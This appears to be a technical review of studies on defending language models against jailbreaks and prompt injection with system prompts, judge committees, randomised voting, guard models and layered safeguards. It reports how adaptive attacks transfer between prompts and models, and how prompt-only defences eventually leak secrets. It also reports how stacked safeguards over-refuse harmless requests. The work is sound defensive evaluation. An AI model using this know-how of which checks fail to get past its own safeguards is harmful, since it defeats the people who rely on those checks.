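Many operators rely on a system prompt that tells the model to be careful. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt describing a cautious, helpful and harmless assistant on open models of up to eight billion parameters. They sent each model 520 harmful requests with and without this prompt, under several kinds of attack. The table gives the success rates for two of these attacks.

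| Model | First attack (with / without prompt) | Second attack (with / without prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.1% / 31.2% | 3% / 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% / 6.5% | 0% / 0.1% |
| Zephyr, preference-trained | 11.7% / 10.4% | 9% / 13% |
| Zephyr, supervised training only | 96.2% / 92.9% | 85% / 94% |
| Mistral, preference-trained on written principles | 8.3% / 16.5% | 15% / 8% |
| Mistral, supervised training on written principles | 84.8% / 84.0% | 17% / 24% |

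The safety prompt usually, but not always, made attacks less successful. On the preference-trained Mistral model, it halved the first attack's success rate and nearly doubled the second's, and both changes were statistically significant. On that model, a copy with the prompt and a copy without it might therefore each resist some attacks that succeed against the other. On the supervised Zephyr model, this could rarely happen with the first attack, because at least 89% of the requests must have succeeded both with and without the prompt.

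Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Llama 2's success rate under one unchanged configuration was 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2% in three comparisons. The safety prompt's nine-point effect on Llama 2 is clearly larger than this variation, but its one-point effects on two of the other models are not.

Machado and colleagues compared the two conditions as separate samples, although both used the same 520 requests. Pairing the results by request would show how many attacks succeeded only with the prompt, only without it, and in both conditions. An ensemble operator needs these counts, and computing them would not require running the models again.

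The attacker's part of the prompt mattered more than the operator's. Removing one line from the user's message cut the first attack's success rate against the supervised Zephyr model from 96.2% to zero, but an attacker who can test different messages would keep that line.

### How far an attack carries over

If a document deceives the company's auditor copy, it may or may not deceive the other four. The relevant measure is transfer across system prompts, the chance that prompt B fails on a text given that prompt A failed on it:

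transfer from A to B = P(A and B both fail) / P(A fails)

For comparison, an operator also needs the transfer from A to A, which is the chance that a text that has defeated prompt A once defeats it again on a second run. If that chance is 80%, and the same text has a 70% chance of defeating prompt B, then using prompt B for the second copy lowers its chance of failing by only ten percentage points.

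Suppose a document always deceives the auditor, which is one of the five copies, and has an independent chance of deceiving each of the other four. If that chance is 50%, the document passes a majority vote 69% of the time and avoids a veto from any copy 6% of the time. If the chance is 10%, it passes a majority vote 5% of the time and avoids a veto 0.01% of the time.

Most published transfer rates do not measure whether an attack transfers between system prompts. In one common test, the researcher takes an attack text made for one harmful request and attaches it to another, so the user's request changes but the system prompt stays the same.

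In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested whether attack texts made for one harmful request also work on others, using 100 requests and 10,000 attack texts for each of four models. They often did on Qwen-2.5-3B and seldom did on Llama-3.2-1B, with Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B in between. Some attack texts failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

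In the fitted models, which request and which text were used accounted for most of the variation in transfer success, while similarity of meaning between the two requests accounted for less than 5%. The same kind of uneven difficulty makes separately written programs fail together. If a few texts work against almost everything, the five-copy example is too optimistic in treating the chances as independent. If the transfer rate were 50% and the attack transferred either to every copy or to none, the document would get past either a majority vote or a veto half the time.

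Ball and colleagues also examined the model's activations. Earlier work had identified a refusal direction, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Attack texts that transferred well tended to push the activations strongly away from this direction, and requests less aligned with it to begin with were easier to attack. A system prompt might change where a request starts along the direction, but all copies of a model share the weights that produce the direction. These shared weights would favour transfer between prompts, although the experiment varied requests, not system prompts.

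*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) also found that attack texts made for one request often work on others. On Mistral-7B, they succeeded on unrelated requests 51.3% of the time, with little difference between categories of request. Training a small add-on that changed how the model represents harmful requests internally reduced the rate to 1.8%. Changing the weights thus removed a weakness that a new system prompt would leave in place, at least for this kind of attack. The same method was less effective against attacks that rework the meaning of the request, lowering their success on Llama-3 only from 50% to 42%.

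Attacks also carry over between models. In Maloyan and Namiot (2025), *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, adaptive attacks on one open-weight judge succeeded 58.3% of the time against another. The rate was 35.2% from open-weight judges to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and 31.8% between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction. Ball and colleagues found that attacks made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than the other way round.

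Copies of one model resemble each other more than any two different models do, so we might expect attacks to transfer between them more often. Wertheizer and colleagues found some support for this. Among models of the same family, those with more similar internal representations had much higher transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Across families the relationship was weakly negative, so similarity does not reliably predict transfer in general. For five prompts on one model, the transfer rates between models suggest that changing the prompt may not stop an attack, but they do not show how often it will.

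### Fixed lists and persistent attackers

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), two prompt-based defences let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap over a wider range of defences. It compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. The comparison exaggerates the gap by an unknown amount, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases selected for being vulnerable.

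He and colleagues explain that most of the defences check whether a piece of text resembles an attack, so an attacker can reword it until it no longer does. Rewording doesn't change the user's task, so they trained a model to check whether each of its actions follows from that task. None of six adaptive attacks then succeeded more than 10% of the time. They warn that putting the same idea in a prompt instead still depends on the model obeying the prompt. Even so, if an operator uses five prompts that all tell the model to check whether a CV looks suspicious, those prompts are probably less diverse than they seem.

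Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, measured how long such defences last. They put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. A second system running the same model tried to extract them over up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each, adapting its approach to the replies. They classed a leak as severe if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, with each secret counting for 0.3.

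| Defence | First severe leak |
|---|---|
| Input screening by fixed rules and a separate model call | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | Round 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | Round 84 |
| System prompt ranked above the user's text | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| All of these together | None in 500 rounds |
| Output filter in ordinary code | None in 500 rounds |
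| All of these together, plus the output filter | None in 500 rounds |

All five defences that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke when used alone. The four that consisted only of prompt wording or formatting took between about 490 and nearly 2,800 attempts to break. None of the five had leaked severely after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them look better than they were.

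The failures also came with little warning. The attacker typically got nothing, or a few harmless phrases, for a long time, and then got all the secrets in a single round. An operator watching for gradual weakening would have had no time to react.

The output filter is an ordinary program that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. It let nothing through in three runs of 5,000 attempts each, whether it ran alone or with the other defences. An attacker cannot persuade the filter, because it does not follow instructions in the text it checks.

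That result is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the scoring program searched for the secrets in much the same way as the filter did, and both could have missed a secret that came out in an altered form. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* describes a 2024 security competition in which models gave away secrets in forms that text filters did not recognise. The paper that reports the result also recommends a product from a company where some of the researchers work.

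An output filter works well for protecting a secret because the operator knows exactly which text to block. The company has no such text to look for, because "safe" is the right answer for most CVs and a filter that sees only the answer can't tell when it was given to a CV carrying an attack. Ordinary code could still limit what a deceived copy can do, for example by refusing to send email while a copy reads a document.

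### Committees of three, five and seven

A committee of judges is another possible defence. Maloyan and Namiot tested committees of models with different architectures, and Maloyan's 2026 thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyses the same experiments further. The table gives success rates for the strongest attack, which was adaptive. Margins of error are 5 to 7 percentage points.

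| Judge or committee | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 alone | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% |
| Three mixed models | 39.4% |
| Five mixed models | 26.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 19.3% |

The thesis reports that committees of five to seven models lowered the attack success rate by 47 to 55 percentage points compared with Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable judge. Compared with Claude 3 Opus, committees of seven lowered it by about 24 points, and committees of three by less than the margin of error. An operator limited to three models might have done about as well using only the best one.

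The interpretation of these numbers depends on whether the attacker targeted the whole committee or a single judge. The thesis describes a search against a single target model, with up to 1,000 queries per attack. It also suggests that committees work because an attack tailored to one model transfers only partly to the others. By that description, most committee members faced an attack tailored to a different model.

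The success rates against individual judges support the same conclusion. When attacked separately, the five judges in the study failed 72.3%, 73.8%, 58.2%, 45.7% and 42.9% of the time. If they failed independently at those rates in a committee, the majority would be wrong 66% of the time. Dependence between their failures could lower that figure, but only to 31%, because an average of 2.93 judges would still fail on each input. The measured figure for five models was 26.8%, below that minimum.

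This comparison is rough, because Maloyan and Namiot varied the committees' membership and took the median when judges gave scores. But it suggests that members failed less often in the committee than when the attacker targeted each one directly. The experiment therefore shows that a committee can weaken an attack on one of its members. It doesn't measure how well the committee would resist an attacker who searched for a text that fooled most of its members.

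Some of the advantage of seven models over five may come from the voting rule. The committee needed at least 60% agreement to reach a decision. Three of five votes meet that threshold, but four of seven are only 57%, so a committee of seven needed five votes. If the researchers counted undecided cases as failed attacks, the larger committee benefited from a stricter rule as well as from two more models.

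Mixed committees did better than committees of one architecture. Maloyan and Namiot call the difference statistically significant, but the thesis calls the observation preliminary and says a separate study would have to measure its size. The difference is consistent with the results for panels on ordinary inputs, where models from different families shared fewer failures. Five prompts on one model would be the extreme case of a single architecture, so the figures for mixed committees do not apply to them.

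Even different models can fail together under an attack not tailored to any of them. When Li and colleagues had four judges score one translation at a time, a fixed attack was the most effective against all four, with a success rate of 94.6%. If that figure is the average across the judges, all four must have failed together on at least 78% of the translations. An attack counted as successful if it raised the score at all beyond what the translation's quality justified, so many of these failures may have been small. When the judges compared two translations, the same attack succeeded only 51.1% of the time.

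Using a stronger model did not guarantee resistance either. In a wider test of seven attacks on ten judges, the attacks succeeded least often against JudgeLM-13B, at an average rate of 62.3%. The average against GPT-5 was 82.8%, although its scores usually moved only slightly. By the jury theorem, adding judges that fail this often would make a majority vote worse.

Maloyan and Namiot describe a public competition in which entrants attacked several model judges at once, writing essays to make them disagree as much as possible. The company's attacker would want a text on which the judges agree, but the competition shows that people can aim at a panel's combined result.

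### Several copies attacked together

None of these studies tests an attacker who searches for inputs that defeat the combined verdict of several copies of one model answering the same question under different prompts. The closest evidence comes from systems in which one model call screens the input and another does the main task.

A separate model call that only looks for attacks can be useful against fixed attacks. Li and colleagues found that adding defensive instructions to a judge's own prompt did not lower the attack success rate, which was 61% to 64% with the instructions and 60% without them. A separate screening call cut the rate to 27%, but it also rejected a third of the harmless translations, which is the usual drawback of a veto.

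The input screening that Deep and colleagues tested is closer still to prompt diversification. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro screened each message and could block it, and another copy with a different prompt answered the messages that passed. The attacker had to get past the first copy, extract the secrets from the second, and get around some fixed rules. This defence was the first of the five to break, ten rounds before a single copy with security rules in its prompt did. Each defence faced only one long campaign, so the order could be due to chance, but adding a screening copy with a different prompt clearly didn't stop the attacker for long.

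The combined defence without the output filter did much better. It used the same screener, but the answering copy also had all the protective instructions. In 5,000 attempts there were 23 minor leaks and no secret came out, even though each part alone had failed within 2,770 attempts. This supports requiring an attacker to defeat several measures at once. It doesn't show how much the second copy contributed, because no test used the same instructions without the screener.

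A direct test for the company would give the attacker the same number of attempts against three systems built on one model: five copies that each use a different prompt, five copies that all use the best single prompt, and one copy with that prompt. The attacker would see only the final verdict, but the experimenter would record every copy's answer. All three systems should reject the same share of harmless CVs, because otherwise a stricter system would look safer than it is. A system that votes on altered versions of the document would need a separate comparison.

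The experimenter should then resubmit each successful document to see how often it works a second time, and try it on a sixth prompt that the attacker never faced. If most of the documents that defeat the five prompts also defeat the sixth, the attacker has found a weakness in the model, and writing more prompts of the same kind will not help much. If most of them fail on the sixth, new prompts force the attacker to search again, but the company would still have to find out how long that search takes.

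## Seven safeguards attacked separately and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, came closer to the test the company needs. They put seven safeguards around one language model, attacked each one separately, and then attacked the full system. Two of the safeguards resemble prompt diversification because they change only the text the model reads. One is a protective system prompt that encourages the model to refuse harmful requests. The other runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the input and takes a majority vote. None of the seven safeguards was a persona.

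The remaining five safeguards check whether a text should be blocked. Two are filters that check for unusual wording. Two are probes that check the model's internal activations for signs of a harmful request, one in an early layer and one in a middle layer. The last is a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful text. In the assembled system, any one of these five can block the text.

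The main target was Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The attacker wanted harmful answers to 100 requests and used two automated searches that adapted to each safeguard. The longer search tried a median of 720 texts per request, and the shorter one tried 24. Each search ran three times, which gives 300 attempts per safeguard. For comparison, a fixed attack added the same text to every request. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful.

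| Safeguard | Longer search | Shorter search | Fixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 32% |
| Protective system prompt | 75% | 7% | 13% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% | 5% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 0% |
| Token filter | 74% | 24% | 32% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 29% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 32% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 0% |

Searches against a safeguard started from texts that an earlier search had produced against the undefended model, so the attacker had more search time in total. A success rate slightly above the undefended one therefore doesn't mean that the safeguard helped the attacker.

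### Three measures of shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people often confuse when discussing layered defences. Suppose an attacker wants answers to ten harmful requests and faces safeguards A and B.

The *separate-attack overlap* is the share of requests on which both safeguards fail when the attacker faces each one alone. If, out of ten requests, the attacker gets answers to requests 1 to 6 from a system with only safeguard A and to requests 4 to 9 from a system with only safeguard B, the overlap is 30%, because both safeguards failed on requests 4 to 6. The attacker may have used a different text against each safeguard.

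The *shared-input overlap* is the share of texts that defeat both safeguards. A tester could take the twelve successful texts from those two attacks and run each against both A and B. If three defeat both, the overlap is 25%. Littlewood and Miller's formula describes this quantity because it assumes that every version receives the same input.

The *assembled success rate* is the share of requests an attacker gets answers to when attacking A and B together. If the attacker gets answers to five of the ten requests, the rate is 50%.

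Two safeguards can have a high separate-attack overlap but a low shared-input overlap. A and B could both fail on the same six requests, but to texts in different styles, so no single text defeats both. Even then, the assembled success rate could be high, because the tester collected those texts from attacks on A alone or B alone. An attacker who faces both will look for texts that defeat both, and may find some that neither earlier attack produced. The assembled success rate can also be lower than the shared-input overlap suggests. If A rewrites the input before B reads it, a text that defeats each safeguard alone may fail against the pair.

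The assembled success rate can exceed the separate-attack overlap. A text that gets past two filters together must get past each one alone, but a search can miss a text that exists. If the search against A fails on request 7, the overlap counts that request as protected, and a later search against both safeguards may still succeed on it.

### What two runs of the same attack have in common

A tester needs to know how much two attacks agree when there are no safeguards before blaming two safeguards for failing together. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the longer search three times against the undefended model and compared which requests succeeded in each run. The correlations (φ) between pairs of runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with a mean of 0.62. This agreement can only come from the requests, the model, the search and the grading.

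The six safeguards other than the guard model form fifteen pairs, whose correlations under separate attack ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair measurably exceeded the control, so these correlations are not by themselves evidence of shared blind spots. Only five pairs were above the control's 0.62, by at most 0.026. That is less than the variation among the control's own three values, which differ by up to 0.094, and much less than the typical 95% interval for one pair in one run, which is 0.34 wide.

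Independent failures would give a correlation near zero, so the result doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently. It doesn't show that they have separate weak points either, since those should give a lower correlation, and two safeguards that did nothing would also have a correlation of about 0.62. The five lowest correlations, from 0.49 to 0.55, all involve the vote over altered copies. But two runs against that vote had a correlation of only 0.42 with each other, so its low correlations with other safeguards may just reflect less repeatable results.

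Most of the agreement arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded on it with no safeguard, then calculated the correlation that remained after allowing for difficulty. The average over the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. Some of the remaining 0.171 may also be due to difficulty, because three runs can measure it only roughly. The estimate from a fitted statistical model was 83%. Allowing for difficulty removed 48% of the correlation with the shorter search, and 34% on Llama 2, a chat model that refuses much more readily. These results vary too much for an operator to apply a single figure to another system.

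Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values don't show that the safeguards have separate weak points. When one safeguard fails 3% of the time and another fails 72% of the time, their correlation (φ) cannot exceed about 0.11. The guard model and the likelihood filter reached that maximum, so the filter probably failed on nearly every request that the guard model failed on.

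### A protective system prompt

The protective prompt cut the fixed attack's success rate from 32% to 13%, and the shorter search's from 22% to 7%. It made no difference against the longer search on Vicuna (75% compared with 74%). On Llama 2, the longer search succeeded 15% of the time without the prompt and 5% with it. A system prompt can therefore make an attack harder without stopping an attacker who searches for long enough. It seems to help more when the model already tends to refuse.

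An operator of several prompts also wants to know whether one text defeats a model both with and without such a prompt. The shared-input data contain an answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final 800 texts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the undefended model, and ran every text against every safeguard. The plain model gave harmful answers to 73.5% of them, and the model with the protective prompt to 71.3%, with a correlation of 0.645. The identity for two members then gives

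P(both fail) = 0.735 × 0.713 + 0.645 × √(0.735 × 0.265 × 0.713 × 0.287) ≈ 0.65

About 89% of the texts that defeated the plain copy also defeated the protected one. If an operator ran both copies and let either one veto, 65% of the texts would still succeed, compared with 71% against the protected copy alone and 52% if the copies failed independently. This suggests that the second prompt adds little. The result directly measures transfer between two system prompts on one model, which the studies of judges and of attack texts did not do. Grading errors account for some of the difference between the copies, so the true difference may be even smaller.

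Those texts came from searches run against one safeguard at a time, and a search that adapts to a prompt does better against it. Texts from the search against the plain model defeated the protected copy 68% of the time. Texts from the search against the protected copy defeated it 79% of the time and the plain model 73% of the time, so the attacker did not have to give up success under one prompt to gain it under the other. Each figure comes from 100 texts from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little.

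### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the voting defence. It follows Ammann and Knight's idea of data diversity, which is to run one program on slightly different versions of the same input. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the user's text and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a checker decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are judged harmful, the system returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the rest.

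Robey and colleagues designed it against attacks that append a string of odd characters to a harmful request. Such strings often stop working if a few characters change. Let α be the chance that one altered copy fails to produce a harmful answer. For a given text the copies are independent, so

P(vote blocks the attack) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

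The original guarantee depends on an assumption about α. Robey and colleagues call an attack string *k-unstable* if it fails whenever at least k of its characters are changed and works otherwise. Then α is the chance that the random changes hit at least k characters of the string. Suppose an attacker adds 100 characters to a request of 140, and the defence changes 24 of the 240 in each copy. If k is 8, the attack will fail on about 86% of the copies, and a vote among ten copies will block it 99.9% of the time.

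SmoothLLM, using more than six copies of the prompt, cut the success rate of the kind of attack it was designed for from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. It only halved the success rate of an attack written in ordinary language on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack and found it no stronger than the non-adaptive one. However, they optimised it against a simplified version of the defence and then transferred it, which is a weaker test than optimising against the defence itself.

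Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) write in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that the assumption "rarely holds in practice". As they changed more characters in attack strings, the attacks' success rate declined gradually. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 falls from about 30% with no characters changed to 4% with six changed, then levels off at 1.3%. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with k of its characters changed still succeeds with probability at most ε.

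Kumarappan and Mehrotra's ε is meant to describe a single attack text, but they estimate it from average success over many texts. An average of 5% could mean that one text in twenty always survives the changes, and an attacker would look for that text. The paper's guarantee applies only to attackers who do not adapt to the altered copies, so it doesn't cover that search.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, analyse any defence of this kind, whatever method it uses to alter the text. Their condition is the jury theorem's, that a single altered copy must defeat the attack clearly more than half the time. To block an attack with probability 1 − ε, where ε is now the failure rate that the operator will accept, it is enough that

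α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

With ten copies and a target of 95%, this bound requires α to be at least 0.89. It is stricter than necessary, since the exact formula gives 95% at an α of about 0.70. If α falls below one half, voting helps the attacker.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the vote with a search for texts likely to work on the altered copies. Its success rate on Vicuna was 65%, compared with 74% for the undefended model. The vote had cut the fixed attack's success rate from 32% to 5%, so most of its protection disappeared once the attacker adapted. The vote still lowered success from 76% to 54% on texts from the search against the undefended model, and from 74% to 60% on texts written to defeat the vote itself.

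On Llama 2, the attack on the vote succeeded half the time, while the attack on the undefended model succeeded only 15% of the time. Most of this difference arose because the search against the vote happened to find stronger attack texts. Those texts defeated the undefended model 42% of the time and the vote 53% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

The vote could still do harm, because random changes can disrupt a model's refusal as well as an attack. The undefended Llama 2 refused 70 of the 100 texts written to attack it, but with the vote in place it refused only 4 of the 100 written to attack the vote. The two sets of texts differ, so these counts don't prove that the random changes caused the drop. Personas carry the same risk, since a role that makes the model more willing to comply adds a vote for the attacker.

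### A separately trained guard

The guard model was the only safeguard that stopped most attacks from the longer search, letting 3% through. The shorter search got past it 19% of the time with one-thirtieth as many attempts, so the number of attempts can't explain the difference. The two searches produced different kinds of text, and the guard detected the longer search's text much better.

The shorter search failed in 81% of its attempts against the guard and 78% with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the 81% failure rate shows that the guard is still useful, but these figures provide little evidence that it stopped this attacker. Searches against a safeguard were given a head start, which could hide part of the guard's effect.

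The ranking of the safeguards therefore depends on the attack. Someone who tested only with the longer search would keep the guard and discard the protective prompt, while someone who tested only with the shorter search would do the opposite. The guard and the protective prompt are each strong where the other is weak, as Littlewood and Strigini's tailored diversity requires. The filters and probes made almost no difference to either search, so they don't show this pattern.

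Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found more evidence that different kinds of safeguard share fewer failures. The test used 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as leaking a password. No attacker adapted to the safeguards. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions and a model judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. With two model judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the 1.1% expected. Choosing judges from different companies did not clearly reduce the overlap.

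The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an area they were not written for. Yang added more rules, which cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught no more of the actions that a group of three judges had let through. Improving one safeguard's score can therefore fail to improve the system as a whole, and the same could happen with a better-written persona.

### What got through the assembled system

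Alotaibi and Ahmed then used the longer search against several combinations of safeguards. The prediction in the table is the separate-attack overlap, which is the share of requests on which every safeguard in the combination failed when attacked alone.

| System on Vicuna | Best member alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
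| Protective prompt and middle-layer probe | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token filter and vote over altered copies | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All except the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs did better than its best member alone. Six safeguards together lowered attack success by seven percentage points more than the best one alone, less than half the predicted gain. With all seven, nearly all the protection came from the guard model, and this test used the search that the guard handled well. On Llama 2, the six safeguards let through 6.3% of attacks. The prediction was 1.3%, and the protective prompt alone let through 5.3%.

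In every combination without the guard model, the predicted attack success rate was too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the safeguards, but much of the gap would appear even if the safeguards did not interact. Two runs against the undefended Vicuna each succeed on about 74% of requests and have a correlation of 0.62, so both succeed on about 67%. The same method would therefore predict a success rate of 67% for a system with no safeguards, which is seven points too low. The gaps for the four pairs are seven to nine points. Requiring six searches to succeed on the same request lowers the prediction further, because each additional search can fail by chance and the method counts that failure as protection.

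The same error would occur with five personas if a tester attacked each one separately and counted only the requests on which all five failed. The ensemble would then look safer than a single copy even if the personas made no difference.

### The cost in refused requests

The safeguards also blocked harmless requests. The undefended Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests written to match the harmful ones. The protective prompt raised this to 39, the vote to 20, and the guard model to 26. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one of them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused separately.

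Interactions between the safeguards must explain those 23, because the test involved no search for an attack and so no luck in finding one. The protective prompt changes the model's instructions, and the vote changes the text the model reads. Together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark of unnecessary refusals, the system refused 398 (99.5%), compared with a predicted 90%.

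Five copies that each read the original CV separately cannot interact in this way, but letting any one of them reject an applicant could still block many honest ones. The protective prompt alone raised refusals on the OR-Bench requests from 16% to 86%, even though it didn't reduce the longer search's success on Vicuna at all. A suspicious-clerk persona might similarly increase rejections of honest applicants.

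### Repeating the test with personas

Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test a set of personas or any other ensemble of differently prompted copies. Both of their target models date from 2023 and have seven billion parameters, far fewer than today's strongest models. They studied jailbreaks, whereas the company's problem is prompt injection. A real attacker could also switch between many kinds of search. The grading was also uncertain. On 618 answers, most chosen because they were hard to judge, a human annotator labeled 80% harmful and the automated grader labeled 65% harmful. Using the human labels where available raised some success rates by up to six points but left no pair above the control.

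The design would suit personas well. The company's five prompts would replace the seven safeguards, and CVs with different hidden instructions would replace the 100 requests. The tester would first run the same search several times against one copy with a plain prompt, to measure how much two attacks agree when the prompt stays the same. This would take at least three runs, because on Llama 2 the first two gave a correlation of 0.50, which no pair of safeguards exceeded, but the third lowered the mean to 0.30, which eight pairs exceeded.

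Next, the tester would attack each persona separately, collect all the resulting documents, and show every document to every persona. This comparison must include the plain copy, because two personas that leave the model's judgement unchanged would appear to share a blind spot. In the original experiment, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 on shared inputs because neither had blocked any of the 800 texts, so both passed on the plain model's answers.

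Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their shared-input comparison only once. A test of personas should also run each prompt twice on every document, at the temperature the company will use, to provide a same-prompt baseline. The last step would be the direct test proposed earlier, in which the attacker attacks all five copies at once.

The experiment is worth running only if the attack sometimes succeeds against the plain copy and some honest CVs get through, which two small trials can check beforehand. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded too rarely to measure the correlations well, and the assembled system refused every harmless request. The test also needs many more than 100 requests. With 100, a typical interval for a correlation was 0.34 wide, and narrowing it to 0.1 would take about 1,200.
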